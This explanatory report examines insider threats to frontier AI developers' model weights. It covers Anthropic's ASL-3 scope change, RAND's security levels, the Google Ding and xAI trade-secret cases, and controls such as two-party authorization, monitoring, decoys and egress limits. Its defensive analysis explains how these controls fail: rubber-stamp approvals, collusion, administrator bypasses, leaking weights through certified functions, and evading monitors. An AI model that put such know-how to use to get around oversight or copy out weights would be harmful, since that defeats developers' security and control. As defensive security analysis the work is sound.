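# Insider threats in frontier AI developers' claims to protect model weights

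## What does a claim to protect model weights promise about insiders?

Model weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, therefore make weight-protection claims, which are public statements that certain attackers are unlikely to steal their weights. Criminal hackers and foreign intelligence services might try to steal weights, but so might insiders, meaning a developer's own employees and contractors. Some insiders work every day on the systems that hold the weights. A developer's claim may cover all insiders, some of them or none.

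### Why a stolen copy escapes the safeguards

RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States, studied the theft of weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), now a common reference among security specialists in the field. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

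Once someone steals the weights, the developer's safeguards fail for two reasons. First, some safeguards are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy runs without them. When customers use Claude, Anthropic's model family, classifier programs read the inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the loss of these safeguards as the reason for protecting the weights. Second, other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a thief can remove that training, as the co-lead of an industry task force on data-center security explained in the talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

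### The parts of a weight-protection claim

A claim to protect model weights consists of an asset, the attackers covered, the strength of protection claimed, and premises about controls. Anthropic's claim of May 2025 is a convenient example because the company published all four parts. The claim rests on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Under the version then in force, Anthropic had to meet the "ASL-3 Security Standard" for any model that reached certain dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 is the third of the policy's AI Safety Levels.

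A claim to protect model weights covers only the weights. Anthropic notes that its wider security program also protects customer data and other intellectual property, but a theft of those would not break the claim about weights. This limit matters more for insiders than for other attackers, because much of what an insider could take is not in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats training techniques and design know-how as a separate asset, which can leave a company in a brief conversation. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them.

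A claim's scope is the set of attackers it covers. The scope Anthropic set in May 2025 included hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, state-sponsored groups making untargeted attacks, and what it called basic insiders. It excluded nation-state attackers, others of comparable skill, and "sophisticated" and "state-compromised" insiders. If an attacker outside the scope stole the weights, the claim would still be true, even though the theft would be a disaster for the developer.

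The strength of a claim is how much protection the developer promises against the attackers in scope. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required measures that make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The phrase includes no probability or time period. A single theft by a criminal gang would therefore be strong evidence against the claim but wouldn't strictly refute it, and careful readers could disagree about how many near misses are consistent with the claim.

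The premises describe what the company does: who can reach the weights, who approves their requests, and how fast data can leave the servers. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls but said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to them. It described one of the most important controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights, as preliminary. Controls with exceptions support the claim only to the extent that the exceptions are few and someone monitors them.

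A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated setting. It begins with a top-level claim, for instance that no employee acting alone is likely to copy the weights. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones: nobody can reach the weights without a colleague's approval, the colleague would notice an odd request, and a bulk transfer would take long enough for someone to stop it. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as access logs or the results of a staged attack. This structure is useful because a critic can point to the step that fails. Anthropic required something similar in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A "Safeguards Report" had to document the measures and make an affirmative case that they satisfied the standard, and the chief executive and a designated officer would then decide based on the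 report.

### Why insiders are a special problem

A working definition of an insider is someone whose job or contract gives them authorized access to an organization's systems or premises. People disagree about whether this includes the staff of partner companies, such as cloud providers. The authorization covers access but not theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction for know-how: an employee who is allowed to see a secret still acts without authorization if they pass it to someone who isn't.

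Most defences, such as passwords, guarded doors, software updates and network barriers, exist to keep unauthorized people out. An outside attacker has to get past them one at a time and may be discovered at each step. An insider has already passed most or all of them, and also knows which systems hold copies of the weights, what normal work looks like, and perhaps which alarms nobody reads. The company cannot remove all insider access, because researchers must train and test the model and engineers must serve it to customers. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to decline. According to RAND, however, most work with weights does not require the freedom to read and copy the whole file, so a company can let people use the weights through interfaces that make copying hard.

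Three different events go under the name of insider theft, and they call for different defences.

In the simplest case, an employee decides to steal the weights out of greed, grievance or conviction. The employee has a valid badge, password and physical security key, so identity checks are useless. Limiting what any one person can do, or requiring a colleague to agree, can help.

An outsider may instead bribe or threaten an employee into helping. RAND lists bribes and extortion among methods of attack, along with "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets its own person hired. The employee's access is again genuine, but the employee now also has the outsider's money and expertise. A disgruntled engineer may not know how to move terabytes without setting off an alarm, but an intelligence service can teach them. An insider recruited, coerced or placed by a government is usually called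 a state-compromised insider.

An outsider can also take over an employee's account or laptop, typically by tricking the employee into giving up a password. The employee is a victim and may not know about it. On the company's systems, the attacker's activity looks like the employee's, at least at first. Identity checks that require a physical security key help here, because a thief in another country who has the password still lacks the key.

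A claim's scope may treat these events differently, and not always clearly. Anthropic's list of May 2025 puts a criminal gang that hijacks an engineer's account in scope, but not a government that bribes the same engineer. If the gang pays the bribe, the list is ambiguous, because it includes organized crime but excludes insiders who can reach the weights. Read literally, the policy's footnote on insiders puts this case outside the claim, since it excludes the risk from any insider with that access, without reference to who is paying.

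### RAND's classes and levels

RAND supplied most of the vocabulary people now use to discuss these questions. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including staff from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. They then listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most of the categories concern software, networks, buildings and suppliers. One, human intelligence, includes the bribes, extortion and candidate placement already mentioned.

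The researchers also defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and asked the experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. The score described the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each as the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number. A defence against a vector is generally first required at the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 on that vector, though the researchers made adjustments after further consultation. The table condenses the definitions of the five classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

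| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Access or backing at the start | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far less skill and money | Up to $1 million | None for syndicates; significant for insiders | SL3 |
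| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

Insiders first appear explicitly in the third row, SL3. RAND says that SL2's threat model excludes them and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", but later makes the weaker claim that a key goal of SL3 is "reducing the risks from insider threats". Reducing the risk from a threat is not the same as thwarting it, so a developer that cites SL3 should say which it means. RAND adds that the same measures also reduce the risk from outsiders who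 pose as insiders or gain control of employees' devices.

OC3 puts insiders in the same class as syndicates, which the researchers acknowledge is an odd pairing. A syndicate has skill but no access, while an insider has access but little else. The researchers group the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. SL3 therefore calls for the measures against both. A company could defend well against syndicates and still be vulnerable to its own staff. Insiders remain a threat above OC3, because higher classes include the capacities of the lower ones. A state can also use an insider, with far more resources behind the attempt.

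RAND's framework rests on expert judgment, with public examples of past attacks where the researchers could find them. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, but their answers varied widely on how feasible particular human-intelligence methods are. RAND describes its lists of measures as an estimate of the minimum, not a standard with which a company can comply. It is also hard to tell from outside which level a company has reached. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, which would put many of them just short of the level that covers insider threats. This was a personal estimate without supporting documents, and it is now well over a year old.

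Anthropic's ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3. Version 2.2 of the RSP lists the RAND report among the guidance to follow where appropriate, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching any of the report's levels. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team with significant access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's claim of May 2025 excludes such a person if that access extends to the systems that process the weights.

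### Having a control and promising a result

A company can leave some insiders out of the scope of its claim and still have controls on them. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. These requirements apply to the employees whom the claim excludes. In its announcement of the new protections, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

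So the company restrains these insiders but makes no promise about the outcome. This position is coherent, because a cautious company may be sure that a control exists and still be unsure whether an insider is unlikely to succeed. The control is part of the company's own conduct, and an auditor can check it by looking. Judging an insider's chances requires a prediction about someone who knows the control and has time to think about it.

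A long list of controls, even one that includes "two-party authorization", doesn't show that the developer promises to protect the weights from its own engineers, though a reader may take it that way. Only the scope of the claim shows that. If the developer has promised that result and its controls turn out to be too weak, it has to strengthen them or withdraw the promise. But a developer that has promised only to have the controls can keep its promise even if an engineer could still take the weights.

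The dispute over Anthropic's claim depends on this difference. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, or any state-compromised insiders. Before that, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that on 22 May the company announced the standard was in force for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the changelog's latest entry is version 3.4, from July 2026. The company called the May 2025 change a minor revision, but it can also look as if Anthropic excluded the employees best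 placed to steal the weights from the standard eight days before first declaring it met. The dispute is over whether the earlier text had promised protection against those employees, and whether Anthropic had good reason to stop promising it.

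## What have insiders taken from AI companies?

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had stolen trade secrets about the supercomputers on which the company trains its AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential documents shortly before he resigned. Both cases concern know-how in documents, not model weights. The Ding case still matters for claims about protecting weights because it is a detailed public record of how long Google, which has a large security team, took to notice a theft by a trusted employee.

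### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. It trains its own models there, including Gemini, and rents some of the capacity to other companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which set out the final charges, Ding's job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software and the models they supported. Google had restricted the secrets in the case to employees whose work concerned them, including Ding.

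He began copying files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. Published figures for how much he took differ widely because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors did not claim that all of this was secret. They alleged that 2,425 pages contained 105 trade secrets, according to The Wire China, an online magazine that covered the trial.

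A trade secret is information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. The secrets in this case described Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and the larger systems it builds from these and other chips. They also covered a custom network card and the software that lets thousands of chips work on one task. The documents could help someone build a supercomputer for training models, but they did not contain a trained model.

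Prosecutors argued that Ding took the documents to advance a second career. About three weeks after his first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and that November he told investors in Beijing that the company would copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. He was still working for Google and had not told Google about either company.

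The prosecution had much weaker evidence that Ding had used the documents, and none that he had forwarded them to anyone. His lawyers described them as personal notes that helped him remember his work, and an expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that one of the lawyers told the jury in closing that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the alleged secrets. The jury still convicted him of theft, which does not require the thief to succeed in using what he took.

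### How Google found out

Google's security staff first questioned Ding in December 2023, more than eighteen months after his first upload. He had just uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator asked him over a video call whether he had another job. Ding, who was in China, said he did not. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's confidential information. The investigator did not know about the earlier uploads and closed the case.

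Ding still had the larger collection. He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Google learned of the main theft only because someone outside the company told it, around 29 December, about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later, then searched the record of his past activity and found the uploads. He had made the first one nineteen months earlier and the last one in the main series almost eight months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

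Google detected the 66 files in December, but nobody had noticed the uploads of the thousands of pages that led to the conviction, even though Google's systems logged them as they happened. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with having detected the theft, which is fair only for the 66 files.

At the trial, Google's security staff gave two explanations for missing Ding's main uploads, according to The Wire China. First, the software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day. At that rate, it would have logged about two billion events over the period of those uploads, and Ding's 1,255 documents would be fewer than one in a million of them. Second, Ding's way of copying removed information that a monitoring program used to recognize sensitive files. Prosecutors treated this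 as a method that helped him avoid detection. It's less clear that he chose it for that reason, since he had habitually taken notes from his first day at the company.

While Ding was in China in early December, he had an intern scan his badge at his Google office so that he would appear to be at work. According to the indictment, Google's safeguards included an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places, but Google did not flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after the company began requiring them to return to the office. An outsider who read only the indictment's list of safeguards could not have known that this one would fail.

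### Theft without a proven link to a state

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage carries a heavier penalty and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury deliberated for less than three hours and convicted him on all fourteen counts.

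In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld Ding's theft convictions. He overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, while prosecutors had presented the theft as taking place between May 2022 and April 2023. The prosecutors argued that a jury could infer that he had the plan from the start, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria doubted that they had ever presented the download to the jury as a theft. In his decision, he called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

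On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the fine at $2,500, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* put it at $25,000.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up program MiraclePlus, which it accused of funding Zhisuan, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese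 firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although prosecutors had alleged that Ding gave a MiraclePlus affiliate a seven percent stake in return for capital.

Ding's conviction for theft stands, but it has not been proven that he acted for a government. This matters for weight-protection claims because, under wording like Anthropic's before May 2025, whether a claim covered a theft could depend on whether a government was behind it. The authorities had Ding's messages, devices and business plans, yet a jury and a judge reached opposite conclusions about whether he intended to help a government. A company investigating its own employee would usually have much less evidence.

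### xAI's accusation against Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. He had joined in early 2024 as one of roughly twenty early engineers on Grok, the company's AI model, and had broad access to its confidential information. The details of what he allegedly did come from xAI's complaint, by way of The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). xAI alleges that Li received about $7 million in cash, including $2.2 million for company shares, and copied documents from his work laptop to a personal system on the day the money became available. Three days later, on 28 July, he resigned. By then, the company claims, he had accepted a job at OpenAI.

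xAI also alleges that Li tried to conceal the copying, and that he admitted it both aloud and in a handwritten document. A written admission would be strong evidence if a court accepted it as genuine. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

If xAI's dates are right, it discovered the copying within about five weeks, far sooner than Google did. In a close parallel to the Ding case, Li signed a document when he left stating that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies. xAI now says those statements were false. A signed statement like this may help a company in court, but it gives little assurance that the information is gone.

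In September 2025 xAI filed a separate, broader suit alleging that OpenAI had obtained confidential information, including source code, by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then filed another complaint, focused on Li. Lin dismissed it in June, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

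Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. According to Konduparty (2026), OpenAI maintains that Li never worked for it and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets. Lin's rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li copied the documents, which is the subject of xAI's suit against him.

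### Know-how is easier to carry and harder to use

Model weights are files that a company can keep in a small number of controlled places. In a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The researchers identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights, compared with the 38 that RAND listed for weights in 2024.

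They also propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each of which adds to the one below and corresponds to a stronger class of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security and sharing information only with people who need it. ISL3 adds formal classification, divided networks and controls aimed specifically at insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5, which address highly capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on its employees' travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and require a government's help. The framework describes the protection that a given insight would probably need against a given attacker, and leaves the company to decide which insights are worth protecting that way.

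All five levels are based on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. This might have reduced what Ding could take. Prosecutors described his job as mainly working on software for graphics chips, yet the stolen documents included detailed specifications of Google's own tensor processing units. But he also worked on those units, according to The Wire China, so a stricter division could have hindered his work. Researchers who cannot see one another's results also lose some of the benefit of working at the same company, and RAND expects the higher levels to restrict ordinary research substantially.

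In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents but not to knowledge, once a person had left the job. His contract with Google, however, obliged him to keep all its confidential information secret. Companies cannot check what departing employees remember, and courts are reluctant to treat ordinary hiring as theft. Lin called it routine for an employer to ask candidates about past projects, and warned that a contrary ruling could expose employers to lawsuits whenever they asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

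Know-how is easy to carry out of a company but can be hard to use elsewhere. A recruiter told Ding that one Chinese company had hesitated to hire him because Google builds most of its own infrastructure, so its engineers might not adapt well to other companies. Someone who steals a model's weights has less to work out because the model is already trained.

Ding's success is poor evidence that a Google engineer could have taken Gemini's weights in the same way, because the files he took were much smaller. Even if each of his 14,000 pages took up a megabyte, a generous estimate, the whole collection would come to 14 gigabytes, about a seventieth of one terabyte. He also moved it over almost a year. A limit on outgoing data that would not have slowed Ding could seriously delay someone copying terabytes of weights. The human failures in the case, an investigator accepting a suspect's word and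 a colleague scanning someone else's badge, would be just as much of a problem if the stolen file were a model.

### What the lack of a weights case can show

The Ding case and the xAI suits concern documents, and neither shows an employee or contractor stealing a frontier model's weights. They don't rule out such a theft, but the irreversible leak that RAND counted in 2024 isn't proof of one, because someone outside the developer's staff could have been responsible.

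A complete search of the public record that found no such theft would be reassuring only to the extent that thefts become public, and Ding's nearly did not. Google's first inquiry ended with a signed statement and no public trace. The second began because Ding had described his plans on a stage. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant in advertising the technology to investors. A more discreet engineer might have boarded the flight on 7 January with the documents. Even after detecting a theft, a company must go to the police or to court before the public is likely to hear of it, and xAI's accusation is known because xAI chose to sue.

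If each theft has a probability *d* of becoming public, independently of the others, the probability that *n* thefts all stay hidden is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For six thefts, that is about 53 percent if *d* is 10 percent, and below 2 percent if *d* is 50 percent. These values of *d* are only illustrative. The two cases cannot be used to estimate *d* or the rate of theft per employee, because nobody can count the thefts that stayed hidden.

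The chance of discovery also depends on the thief. Someone who posted the weights online or offered them to many buyers would probably attract attention, so an empty public record would be reasonable evidence that such thefts are rare. It would be much weaker evidence that thefts on behalf of governments are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that wanted the model for its own use would have good reason to run it in private.

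## How do access limits, two-party authorization and monitoring restrain an insider?

To steal model weights, an insider has to reach them, copy them and move the copy out of the company before anyone stops the transfer. Access minimization reduces the number of people who can try. Two-party authorization requires a would-be thief to get a colleague's approval. Monitoring gives the company a chance to notice the theft, and a limit on outgoing data gives it time to respond. In a safety case, each control would be a premise supporting the claim that an insider is unlikely to succeed. Each premise holds only under certain conditions, which a list of controls usually leaves out. For example, Google had restricted access to its secrets and logged Ding's uploads, but he still copied files for almost a year.

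### Fewer people and narrower access

Access minimization means reducing how many people can reach the weights, what they can do with them and for how long. It has to begin with controlling copies, because a company doesn't know who has access if researchers can duplicate the weights onto any convenient server. At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies on the internal network if the company blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and employees cannot make another copy on their own.

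RAND then limits how many people may have each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 may run code of their own choosing on the weights in an environment that restricts what comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. No outside service has access, and everyone must renew their permissions periodically. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

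The disagreement matters less if most people work through interfaces that make copying hard. A customer who sends text to a model and gets text back uses the weights without seeing them. RAND describes three ways to give employees more flexibility than a customer has while still protecting the weights.

One way to limit access is to let staff use the model only through a small set of functions that the security team has certified. A researcher who is fine-tuning a model (training it further for some purpose) could submit inputs and receive the results from the model's last layer, then submit the error signals used in training and receive the corresponding signals for the inputs. Neither function returns the weights. Certification is difficult because a function that looks harmless can still leak all the weights. If a function returns the single weight at a given position, an engineer can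 run it for every position. An engineer can also extract weights by running the model with a scoring formula they designed.

Another option is to let researchers run any code but cap the output. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher and perhaps 50 accounts with quotas. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need about 83 years. If all 50 worked together, they would need only 20 months, because their combined quotas would come to 60 percent of the model's size each year. RAND also suggests keeping total output below one percent of the model's size a year. These figures are only examples, but a company that adopted the quotas without the overall cap would be relying on its researchers not to work together to steal the model.

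The last option is a room with computers that have no outside connections. Engineers can do anything with the weights there, because nobody can carry out terabytes in their head or on paper. This depends on keeping storage devices out, and RAND warns that it may become harder to be sure nobody has one.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it gave employees only the access their roles required, ended sessions after a time limit and restricted where data could be stored. It did not report how many people could access the weights, so outsiders cannot compare its practice with RAND's numbers.

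Even an accurate count of users can understate how many people can reach the weights. An engineer who maintains the storage servers or the permissions system may be able to read the weights without appearing on any list of people who work with them. People who change jobs also keep their old permissions unless someone revokes them. Anthropic's list of threats includes "privilege escalation", in which someone with legitimate but limited access finds a way to expand it, so removing someone's access protects the weights only if that person can't regain it.

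### A request for access

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommended two-party authorization almost two years before the company activated its ASL-3 protections. It compared the rule to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. Manufacturers, food producers and financial firms already used similar rules, it noted, and large technology companies used them against insiders. Anthropic wanted frontier developers to apply the rule to every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying their models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

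By May 2025, Anthropic had automated this procedure for access to weights. An engineer who needs the weights to investigate a fault, for example, identifies herself with her physical security key and writes a justification. She could lie, but her justification would stay on record, and someone could later compare it with the work she did.

A second person must then authorize the request when she makes it, and an earlier approval doesn't count. If they agree, she gets access that expires automatically after a limited period.

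Automatic expiry is most useful against outsiders. If 200 engineers are eligible for access and each uses it for four hours a month, on average only about one of them has live access at any moment. A criminal who hijacks an account at random probably can't use it to reach the weights. The security team also has fewer sessions to watch. Anthropic gives both reasons for its system and explains the first in terms of a compromised account. An eligible engineer who intends to steal the weights can make another request, so the main obstacle for her is the colleague who must approve it.

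The colleague who approves an engineer's request for access controls only whether she gets in. Once she has access, she may be able to do things her justification never mentioned, unless the interface prevents them. At SL5, RAND would not let anyone work with the system alone, including authorized staff. A supervisor can see what the engineer does, but has to be present for the whole session.

### How approval fails

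An approver has to understand the request, have time to examine it and feel free to refuse. These conditions are easy to lose. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, an approver who handles ten a day will see one about every four years, after approving thousands of honest ones. Refusing an honest request annoys a colleague and delays their work, while approving a dishonest one has no immediate consequences. Google's employees swiped badges for one another when they regarded the rule as a formality, and employees could easily treat an approval button the same way. Companies can make routine approval less likely by choosing the approver at random or from another team. At SL3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen, and accepts that this may cause significant delay.

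Even an attentive approver can be deceived. RAND points out that a spy who recruits an employee can hide their own identity and invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs. A thief inside the company could deceive an approver in the same way, and would have the advantage of knowing which technical problems the team has.

Collusion is harder for the thief, because it means revealing the plan to someone who might report it. That risk is the main benefit of two-party authorization against insiders, and it is greatest when the thief can't choose the approver. The benefit is smaller against a government, which might place or recruit two employees who never have to trust each other. Requiring more approvers would help but would cause more delay. At SL4, RAND would have developers guard the hardware that holds the weights so that even two people together couldn't physically reach it without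 further approval.

Some access to the weights doesn't require a request. The programs that serve a model to customers have to read its weights constantly, and anyone who can change such a program may be able to use its access. Engineers who repair failures at night may also keep permanent permissions. Anthropic recommended in a 2023 post that nobody have persistent access to critical production systems, but its May 2025 policy refers to insiders with "persistent access" to systems that process the weights. This wording leaves open the possibility that some employees could bypass the request procedure, though it doesn't prove that anyone had such access.

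The approval system is software, so an administrator who can edit its code, add an approver or switch it off in an emergency could grant themselves access. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass two-party approval of security-related code, whether by forcing a change through, opening the files directly or exploiting a flaw. In 2025 Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contained weights and security infrastructure. It also required cryptographic signatures on changes and made particular teams responsible for the most important parts. It did not say what the remaining exceptions to its controls were, and one that lets an administrator skip approval would be far more serious than one for an old laptop.

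RAND addresses the administrator problem with two measures at SL4. First, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to see and block them. RAND proposed this against an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and approves a malicious change overnight, but it would also hinder two employees working together. The second measure is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only code that auditors have approved, so the server's administrator can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use on AI chips. It would also give more power to the people who approve the code.

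### Logs, alerts and decoys

Monitoring can stop a theft only if a system records what the insider does, something flags that record, and a person recognizes what it means and acts on it. In Ding's case, the system recorded his activity but the later steps failed. Anthropic described a central log with automated analysis, alerts for suspicious activity and constant monitoring of its network. It also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum RAND suggests for a large company at SL3.

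Insiders are hard to detect because their ordinary work resembles the early stages of a theft. An alert for an unknown user reading the weights won't go off when an authorized engineer reads them. At SL3, RAND recommends looking for jumps in the volume of data, unusually long connections and large outputs that aren't readable text. Security staff also manually inspect a sample of activity. At SL4, all communication with the protected system has to match one of a small number of familiar patterns, and anything else triggers an alert. This is practical only if people use the system for a few well-understood purposes, so monitoring at this level depends on the developer having already minimized access.

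An insider may also know how to avoid or alter the monitoring. RAND calls for logs that nobody can edit from SL2 onward, and for hardware that enforces this at SL4. It also recommends that some monitoring systems be hidden from most employees at SL4. Anthropic, by contrast, gives all full-time employees the complete version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's goals for its safeguards. The public version omits some details, partly to avoid informing attackers about current protections. Sharing the complete version helps employees hold the company to its goals. It could also help a dishonest employee, though the public can't tell how much the missing details would reveal.

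Decoys, or honeypots, are meant to expose someone who is exploring a company's systems. A company might put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to visit, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the copy. Anthropic uses decoys. RAND includes them at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. They seem especially weak against an engineer who already knows where the real weights are.

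Colleagues can notice things that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only thieves who were caught, and people may reinterpret a colleague's behaviour once they know about the crime, so the true proportion could be lower. RAND recommends training employees to report suspicions, running background checks on all hires and screening people with access to the weights every six months. It also suggests telling employees that the company monitors access, which may deter some of them.

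A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strong identity checks for privileged users and a way to revoke their access quickly. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour after it learned of his presentation in Beijing. Whether an hour is fast enough to prevent the theft of a model depends on how quickly an insider can copy its weights out.

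### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress bandwidth control limits how much data can leave a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through the data center's connections. This holds even if the thief has valid permissions and a complicit approver. The control is therefore unusually valuable against insiders, as long as they can't change the limit or get around it.

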